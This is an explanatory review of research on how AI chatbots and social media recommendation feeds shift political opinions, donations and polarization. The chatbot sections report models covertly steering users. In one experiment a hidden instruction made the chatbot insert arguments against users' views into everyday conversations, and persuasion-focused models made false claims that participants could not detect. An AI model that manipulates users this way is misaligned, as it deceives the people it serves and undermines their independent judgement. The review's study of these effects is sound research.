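Hause Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with election candidates in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. In late summer 2024 they asked over 2,300 Americans to rate their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100 and then to talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured one of them. Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and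 falsehoods, can sway voters*. Chatbots that agreed with the participant had little effect. A month later, the shifts were smaller but still measurable.

Scientific American reports stronger results among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris. Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than talk of a candidate's personality, and the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The researchers had told the models to be truthful, so two chatbots with that instruction may still mislead people to different degrees if they support opposite sides. Nature Asia cautions that the effects may not carry over to a real campaign, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

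### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

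| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

During coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

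The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is stronger evidence that information matters than the earlier correlation, because the researchers changed the amount of information directly. It isn't conclusive, since shorter and slower replies differ in other ways too.

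Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. All the conversations took place in text between strangers, so the results are little evidence of how well canvassers or friends persuade people in person.

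### From opinions to actions

A campaign ultimately wants people to act, for example by voting, donating or signing a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between how much AI changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour, so an argument that changes opinions considerably may still produce few signatures.

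Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI was also better at raising money. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect.

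Participants could sign a petition or give away part of a bonus in seconds, right after the conversation. People usually vote days or weeks later, after seeing many other messages, so these results can't simply be converted into votes.

### Slanted chatbots used for information

The usual worry about companies' chatbots is that people will ask for information and absorb a political slant with it. The chatbots seldom state any aim of changing people's minds.

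In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. They secretly gave it a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant, and had 299 American Democrats and Republicans use it for two tasks. In one, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and asked the chatbot for feedback.

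Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. On the obscure topics, people also tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it was not their own party's. But on topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral one had already moved both parties to the left, so a chatbot may influence people even without an instruction to take sides.

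Most participants treated the chatbot like a search engine. About 81 percent of first questions on the obscure topics were some version of "What is this?", and only about 6 percent of participants asked for the model's opinion. The conservative chatbot emphasized safety and sacrifice, and the liberal one emphasized equality and people in need, but neither used noticeably different persuasion techniques from the neutral one.

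This is good evidence that an undisclosed slant can influence a decision, but the slant was unusually strong because the researchers told the model which side to take on each topic. Commercial chatbots usually have no such instruction. The researchers also measured opinions right after the conversation and used only one model, which is now very old.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied the slant that models already had. Before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, 695 registered American voters discussed his and Trump's policies in five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. Another 240 people wrote down their thoughts on similar questions without a chatbot. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three tended to favour Biden, even when talking with Trump supporters.

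Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, while his lead in voting preferences rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The second change looks much larger because the researchers counted anyone above 50 as a Biden voter. If ten people are all at exactly 50 and two of them move to 55, the average rises by only one point, but Biden goes from no lead to a lead of 20 percentage points. The best estimate of the chatbots' effect, from the comparison with the 240 people who only wrote, is an increase of 1.5 to 2.3 points out of 100, depending on the model.

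Undecided participants moved most, from 50 to 54.2 on average. Trump supporters moved from 8.1 to 10.6, and Biden supporters did not move. Some Trump supporters reacted against the slant. One complained about "the crap the AI spouted (though well spoken)" and liked Biden even less afterwards.

Potter and colleagues can't say whether the slant caused the shift. Undecided voters moved further towards Biden when a model's answers favoured him more, which fits that explanation. Among Trump supporters there was no such pattern, and Llama 3, the model with the strongest slant, had the smallest effect. A fair account of Biden's policies might also have moved some people who knew little about them.

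A later experiment suggests that models also pull people towards the models' own policy positions. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position. People who followed the news or knew chatbots well were no more resistant than others. Aldahoul and Ibrahim also compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that many models look moderate only because their strongly partisan positions on different subjects cancel out. A model with a balanced overall score could therefore push users to the left on one issue and to the right on another.

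In all three experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. The results are most relevant to people who go to a chatbot with a political question, as Adam Johnson did with his West Virginia ballot.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most people use chatbots for things other than politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a company could quietly change its users' opinions during everyday use. They built a chatbot app with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user chose Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters by email in California, Florida and South Dakota.

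Participants used the app for four weeks so that they could get used to it. They could also bring along a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. On 4 August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the app had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone.
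- For 1,106 people, the app had no such instruction.
- Another 632 people also used the ordinary app, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. They gave the model a hidden instruction to wait until such a topic came up, then add one or two sentences arguing against the user's view of the policy, at most once per conversation. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

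The chatbot raised universal basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations in the hidden-instruction group. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered the subject, although the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to every participant's app. By the end, 60 percent of the group had encountered the subject.

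After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 SD, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error that reaches down to zero. In an imaginary referendum on payments of $1,500 a month, this would change the result by about one percentage point, though that estimate could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much, equivalent to 21 percentage points in the same referendum. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no sign that the effects of the hidden arguments accumulated.

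### Why rarity is only part of the answer

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never met the argument. To estimate the effect on people who did, Velez and colleagues divided it by the increase in the share of participants who received the treatment. Mentioning universal basic income was not enough to count. The chatbot had to argue the side it had been assigned, and the hidden instruction raised the share of people with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points:

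0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The calculation assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through those conversations. If rarity explained everything, the result should be close to the 0.36 SD of the open conversation, but it is only about a fifth of that.

If everyone who met a hidden argument had moved as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect across the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The observed effect was less than a fifth of that. The hidden arguments missed about half of the participants, which cut the effect in half, and something else reduced it more than fivefold again.

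One reason is that the argument was so brief. The sentences that named universal basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. This fits the British finding that people respond to large amounts of information, since a passing remark in an answer about a household budget gives them very little.

Time may also have weakened the hidden arguments' effect. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while someone might have seen a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had said something that gave the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect was larger, at about 0.14 SD after adjusting for exposure, but still only two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people also chose when to discuss money or work, so they may differ from the rest.

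Having more persuasive conversations didn't seem to change people's opinions more. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's opinions moved no further than the second's.

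The models and the secrecy are less likely explanations. In a separate test, both models moved opinions strongly in whole conversations about universal basic income, by 0.56 SD for DeepSeek and 0.82 SD for Claude. A hidden slant can evidently work too when people are already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the team asked participants to discuss social media with the app, which had secret instructions either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. People who got the defence became 0.17 SD more favourable to social media. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had nearly disappeared after nine weeks.

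| What people experienced | Shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks with hidden arguments about basic income, everyone assigned | 0.034 SD |
| The same, adjusted for exposure | 0.07 SD |
| The same, adjusted, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
| A requested discussion of social media with a hidden slant | 0.17 SD |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 SD |

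### What users noticed

Even these few sentences made people slightly more critical of the app. Those in the hidden-instruction group were slightly more likely to say that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). But they trusted it about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages.

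A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and more users would notice. Velez and colleagues therefore doubt that changing a chatbot's instructions can produce persuasion that is both effective and secret. People quickly noticed one clumsy attempt, when Grok suddenly began bringing up South Africa. The argument is weaker if users have no better alternative, or if they dislike the bias but keep using the product, as they did here.

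### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. People's opinions on universal basic income are relatively weakly held, and the researchers paid people to talk and nudged them towards economic topics. A company that wanted to influence opinions on abortion would have had very few chances, since the subject came up in 0.04 percent of conversations on the app. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent.

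Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and they didn't train the models to persuade or feed them slanted search results. Participants had known the app for only a month, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The sample was also more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate in those states. The team cancelled a further survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long that effect lasted.

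The experiment also tested a campaign on only one issue. A chatbot with a general lean to the left or right would have many more opportunities to express it, in answers about taxes, crime, schools and foreign policy. Velez and colleagues reply that outside auditors would then have more chances to detect the lean. That is true of a sudden change, but most chatbots have had a measurable slant for years and people still use them.

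Political questions remain a small part of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Nearly 6 percent concerned politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so even a small share amounts to many conversations, and an effect of one percentage point could decide a very close election.

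People who raise politics with chatbots are probably more interested in it than most. Velez and colleagues point out that such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. Down-ballot races may be an exception.

### Warnings and the belief that a chatbot is biased

People are harder to persuade when they expect a chatbot to be slanted. Before the conversations in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasize one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinions by about 48 percent. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference.

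The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 48 percent. The models nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Some of the measured change would therefore have happened without the conversation, and a warning couldn't prevent it.

Politicians now attack chatbots as partisan, as President Trump did in his executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Such attacks can also warn people that a chatbot may be biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party.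 The strongest version of this message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

In the group without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who saw the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, a drop 28 percent smaller. Democrats and Republicans both became more resistant. They also wrote more and argued back more in the conversations, which shows that they were still paying attention.

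These experiments appear to conflict with the one by Fisher and colleagues, in which about 54 percent of participants with a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, yet their opinions shifted as much as those of the other participants. But Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only after the conversation, and people who notice bias may differ from people who don't. Their sample was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from noticing bias. The warning experiments are more convincing because they assigned the warnings at random. A warning may also work better before the conversation, when people can question each claim as they read it.

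However, awareness weakens persuasion without preventing it. Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them and changed their views anyway. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people rated the open conversation as far more biased than a neutral chat (by 1.28 SD), but it still changed their minds. A label saying only that a message is AI-generated gives readers no reason to suspect a motive, and such labels didn't reduce the effect of messages in earlier research, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues.

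A warning can also make people less likely to accept accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful and present the economists' view. Of the people who saw no warning, 34 percent gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest one. The warnings also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots generally. The warning that Orchinik and Rand used didn't significantly lower that trust, but they haven't tested whether it makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just more stubborn.

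### Do people also learn something?

The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that chatbots can improve political knowledge. Before the conversation, 93 percent of people in the original pool held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. After three rounds with ChatGPT, participants moved a long way towards the economists' position, whichever party they supported. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

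This is also persuasion, with a better-supported message. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured whether people agreed with a statement but did not test whether they understood the reasons for it. Some of the six beliefs also mix facts with values. Someone can know the economic research on rent control and still support it to protect current tenants.

The results depend on the chatbot being told to correct a particular mistake truthfully. None of these experiments tested whether people learn more about politics when they use chatbots in their own way. Asking people whether they had learned something would not answer that question, because participants who talked with the most persuasive AI felt that they had learned a lot from its false claims as well.

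## What video feeds and creators do to political beliefs

A video platform can influence political beliefs through its recommender, which selects the videos to offer, and through creators, who may persuade the people who watch their videos. Researchers study the recommender's effect by changing what a feed offers and letting people choose what to watch. They study the effect of the videos themselves by getting people to watch particular videos or follow particular creators.

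A change in how videos are ranked can have only a small effect on political beliefs even if the videos are persuasive. Suppose watching ten extra conservative clips would move a typical viewer 0.1 standard deviations (SD) to the right. If every clip has the same effect, a new ranking that leads people to watch two more of those clips would move them by only about 0.02 SD, which few experiments could detect.

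### Five videos on a copy of YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". People worry about filter bubbles, in which a recommender keeps offering videos from the side a user already prefers, and rabbit holes, in which the videos also become more extreme.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas in four experiments with 8,883 Americans. The researchers built a website that resembled YouTube and stocked it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

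In three of the experiments, the researchers picked the first video, and participants then chose each further video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. Others got two from each side. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from either side at random. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy roughly a week before the session and again right after it.

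The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowering it among conservatives' choices by 12. Policy views hardly changed. Only two differences were significant, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more so. Trust in the media did not change consistently, nor did affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

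One likely reason is that the slanted recommendations changed little of what each person watched. Participants chose at most four videos, so a shift of 12 percentage points is about half a video per conservative, and 6 points is about a quarter of a video per liberal. People who watched only one side's videos for an evening might change their views more. But on a real platform, too, a slanted ranking can affect people only through the videos they watch.

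The first video mattered more than the ranking. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, but with balanced recommendations there was no clear difference. The difference under slanted recommendations shows that the experiments could detect a change in attitudes.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" effect of watching increasingly extreme videos. YouTube's actual recommendations on these subjects didn't become more extreme, so the researchers made their own fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos. Each participant watched a sequence that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Making the videos more extreme had no detectable effect, but whether the sequence was liberal or conservative had a modest effect on moderates.

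Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their first three experiments could reliably detect ranking effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy scale, or 2 to 4 points out of 100, but not smaller ones. They also can't rule out effects that take months or years to develop, or strong effects on a small group of susceptible people. They studied only two issues, and the recommendations didn't depend on anyone's viewing history. Twenty-three minutes is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of using YouTube. The researchers had trouble finding enough participants, so a controlled experiment large enough to detect much smaller effects may not be feasible.

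### A month of extra news

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024), 2,142 frequent YouTube users installed a browser extension for a month. For two of those weeks, the extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab on some participants' computers, and YouTube counted these videos as part of their viewing history. Other participants saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a third group used YouTube as usual.

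After the hidden videos, YouTube recommended more news, and people watched more of it. Their viewing also covered a wider range of political viewpoints, especially among conservatives, and the change outlasted the intervention. The banner had no observable effect, so recommendations evidently influenced people's viewing more than advice did.

Yet the extra news changed none of the outcomes in the final survey, which included political participation, affective polarization, support for democratic norms and how accurately people judged true and false claims. This is good evidence that a recommender can change what people watch without noticeably changing their attitudes. It is weaker evidence about slanted feeds, because balanced news doesn't consistently push people to the left or right.

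### Five new creators before an election

In both YouTube experiments, people spent little time with any one creator. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, studied what happens when people follow the same creators for months. They surveyed 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 in August 2024, again shortly before the November election, and again in January 2025. They encouraged most participants to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube until late December. An algorithm matched the creators to each person's interests.

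The researchers randomly assigned each of these participants to one of three kinds of creator:

- Political creators covered news and current affairs from a progressive and often partisan point of view.
- Mostly apolitical creators usually made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities. A programme called the Better Internet Initiative paid them to add about ten videos each on climate change, democracy, economic justice or public health. These videos avoided party politics, but their messages were liberal.
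- Non-political creators posted comedy, travel, animals, music and similar material.

Some participants received only the recommendations, and others could earn $1 for each creator they followed. Another group could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes by correctly answering at least four of five questions about their creators. The questions covered non-political details of the videos so that the quizzes would not teach anyone about politics. A control group was not recommended any creators, and a separate group received short summaries of the Better Internet Initiative's messages by text and email.

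People in the quiz groups reported watching 11 to 15 videos from each creator, and the viewing histories that some participants shared broadly support this. People without quizzes watched far fewer videos, so the main results come from the quiz groups. Each quiz group had only about 360 people, and the control group had about twice as many, so the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the total of 4,716 participants.

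The table shows how the three quiz groups differed from the control group just before the election. The knowledge questions covered current political news, such as which state Tim Walz governed, and the control group answered 43 percent of them correctly.

| Creators followed | Share of their videos that were political | Correct answers about political news | Policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 77% | +19 percentage points | 0.025 SD to the left |
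| Mostly apolitical | 20% | +10 percentage points | 0.053 SD to the left |
| Non-political | 10% | +5 percentage points | 0.098 SD to the right |

### Why the comparison group matters

Compared with people who followed non-political creators, those who followed progressive political creators were about 0.12 SD more liberal, and those who followed progressive but mostly apolitical creators were about 0.15 SD more liberal. Chmel and colleagues emphasise these differences when they report policy shifts of about 0.1 SD. But between two-thirds and four-fifths of each difference comes from the non-political group's move to the right. Neither progressive group differed significantly from the control group.

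All three quiz groups had a reason to open their apps more often, so comparing them with each other separates the effect of the creators' messages from the effect of extra time online. A campaign that wanted to know what it would gain by recruiting followers for progressive creators would care more about the comparison with the control group, where the gain was small and uncertain.

The rightward move is the most surprising result, since it isn't clear why comedy and animal videos would make people more conservative. By January, the non-political group reported spending about 13 percent more time on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube than the control group. The participants leaned liberal, but the YouTube videos they watched were evenly balanced between left and right, so the extra time may have exposed them to more material to the right of their own views. The conservative videos may also have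 been more persuasive than the liberal ones. The 2024 TikTok audit, which found a Republican skew in the feeds of new accounts, fits either explanation.

The shift may also have been due to chance. It was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and not after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. By January, the groups no longer differed clearly in their policy views.

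### Donations, votes and turnout

The donation results are stronger because they don't depend on which comparison group the researchers use. In January, when participants could choose causes to support, both progressive groups favoured liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points (0.15 SD) more than either the control group or the non-political group. It's odd that donations still differed when stated policy views no longer did. Giving money may reveal something that survey answers miss, or one of the two results may be a fluke.

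People who followed political creators also became more favourable to the Democratic Party and Kamala Harris, and they were several percentage points more likely to report voting for her. The researchers found no significant effect on voter registration, turnout, protest or other political activity. They used official voter records as well as survey answers, with permission from 1,771 participants to check their records. Turnout in 2024 was the second highest since the 1960s, so there may have been fewer people left to mobilise.

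The mostly apolitical creators influenced policy views about as much as the political ones, although their followers probably saw about a quarter as many political videos. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion was greatest among people who felt most connected to their creators. The pro-China influencers on TikTok, who mostly avoided politics, also persuaded people better than state media did. A creator who mostly talks about food may be more convincing on health insurance because viewers don't expect a political message from them. But the political and mostly apolitical creators also differed in subject matter and partisanship, so this experiment can't show that trust explains the mostly apolitical creators' influence.

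### How far the creator results generalise

The quizzes are the main reason these results may not apply to everyday life. Participants watched 9.5 times as many of their creators' videos in weeks when a quiz was open, so many of them may have been studying for it. People who choose to follow a creator may trust that creator more, as Chmel and colleagues argue, but they may also already agree with the creator, so their beliefs may have less room to change.

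The study included no conservative creators, so it can't show whether they are equally persuasive. Some of the researchers manage the Better Internet Initiative, which gives them an interest in the result, although only the academics handled the data. The team also used one-sided statistical tests for the effects it had predicted, which makes it easier for those effects to count as significant.

Other evidence on creators is mixed. Chmel and colleagues cite a month-long field experiment by Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2025), who found no change in attitudes among college students. A month may be too short for people to form an attachment to a creator, or the true effect may be so small that only some experiments detect it. Creators also risk losing their audience when they turn to politics. Kim and York (2025), also cited by Chmel and colleagues, found that loyal followers of Instagram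 influencers became less engaged with them when the influencers suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The longest field experiments on ranking come from platforms where text matters more than video. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to stay on one of two feeds for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The algorithmic feed selects and orders posts, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

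About three-quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, so they could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and switching it off for the rest.

Switching the algorithmic feed on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the feed off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

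The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants saw in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one. Posts from news organisations made up 27 percent of the chronological feed and 11 percent of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from about 22 to 27 percent. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both feeds, so the algorithmic feed leaned right only relative to the chronological one.

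Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect was one-way because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Users who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing those activists in the chronological feed if they had later switched it off. People who had used the algorithm for years had probably already followed such accounts, so switching it off changed less of what they saw.

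This can't be the whole explanation, because the share of users who followed any conservative account was only 3.7 percentage points higher after the switch. People may also keep opinions they have formed, whatever their feed shows them later. Or the users who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently from the start. They were older and better educated on average. The result held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but personality could still matter. This group had only about 1,200 participants.

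### Less hostility in the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) rearranged only polarizing political posts, whereas a switch to chronological order changes almost everything in a feed. For ten days in the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users had a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight traits, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these traits counted as polarizing, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

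In one experiment, the researchers moved these posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91 percent fewer of them than a control group did. After a week, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, the researchers added polarizing posts from the participant's own side, and participants felt 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer of these posts, and more while using the feed with added posts, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

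The effect of removing the posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The second group saw only 23 percent more polarizing posts than its control group, yet its feelings changed by about as much as those of the group that saw 91 percent fewer. This might mean that a few extra hostile posts do a lot of harm, but the margins of error are too wide to tell.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an effect lasts. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reliable sources. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would find valuable.

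Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.03 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That is no larger than the change Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, though the two studies used different measures and rankings. News knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence didn't change. Time spent on X rose slightly, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, but the researchers found no sign that dropouts had distorted the result.

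Of the five alternatives, only the one that also moved insults down and the one that added news reduced polarization significantly on their own. Extra news had no measured effect on attitudes in the YouTube experiment, but that experiment was much smaller and probably couldn't have detected a shift of 0.03 SD.

### Why Meta's experiments found no effect

Earlier experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had no detectable effect on polarization or the other political attitudes measured, according to Stray and colleagues. During the 2020 election, researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. In other experiments, they reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads.

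The reranking experiment on X conflicts with these findings less than one expert suggests, because the researchers changed different things in their studies. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, the expert presents the experiment as a direct challenge to the findings.

Switching off the algorithm had no effect on attitudes in Meta's chronological feed experiment or on X. Both results make sense if an algorithm influences people mainly when they first use it. Experiments in which people left Facebook provide some support for this. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving in 2020 seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. People who leave a platform also lose the accounts they followed there, which they would keep if they switched to a chronological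 feed.

A chronological feed also doesn't specifically remove hostile posts, so a user who follows people who insult the other party will still see those insults. Piccardi and colleagues moved these posts out of view, which may be why their change affected feelings towards the other party and a switch to chronological order did not.

A post's tone may affect polarization more than the side it takes. Polarization changed little when Meta's researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources, or when Liu and colleagues offered people more videos from one side. Removing hostile posts reduced polarization slightly.

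These explanations are plausible, but the experiments also differed in platform, year and platform owner. Gauthier and colleagues point out that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to users of both parties. An algorithm that showed each user more posts from their own side might not move average opinion.

### From text posts to TikTok

Results from X may not apply to video feeds, partly because X users see much more politics. About half of the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded were political. In the control group of the creator experiment, the typical participant who shared a YouTube history watched 930 videos in about four months, and on average 7.4 percent were political. That is roughly 70 political videos, or one every two days, so even a strong slant in them would have less opportunity to influence viewers.

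Following accounts also matters less on TikTok, where the algorithm picks most of what people watch whether or not they follow the creator. A slant there might disappear as soon as the company corrected the ranking, because the accounts people follow would do less to keep it going. But the company has more control over what each user sees while the slant lasts.

The creator experiment suggests that when a recommender promotes certain creators, the other videos people watch may not change much. People who followed five progressive creators watched more of those creators' videos, but the political mix of everything else they watched on YouTube didn't change significantly. The creators' videos made up only about 6 percent of the YouTube videos they watched. A recommender that promoted many such creators at once could make a larger difference.

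Video may also persuade people differently from text. After months of watching a creator talk to the camera, viewers can come to feel that they know the creator, and the creator experiment gives some reason to think such familiarity increases persuasion. The language model that Piccardi and colleagues used to find hostile posts analyzed only the posts' text. A model that analyzes only a video's transcript would miss any hostility in the speaker's tone of voice or in an unflattering picture.

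Researchers also have a practical reason for studying text. A browser extension can rearrange a feed on a computer, but Stray and colleagues couldn't change what people saw in mobile apps. In the creator experiment, 95 percent of participants regularly used social media on a phone. Researchers would probably need TikTok's help to test its ranking in the mobile app, where most people use it.

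## Chatbots and political videos tested side by side

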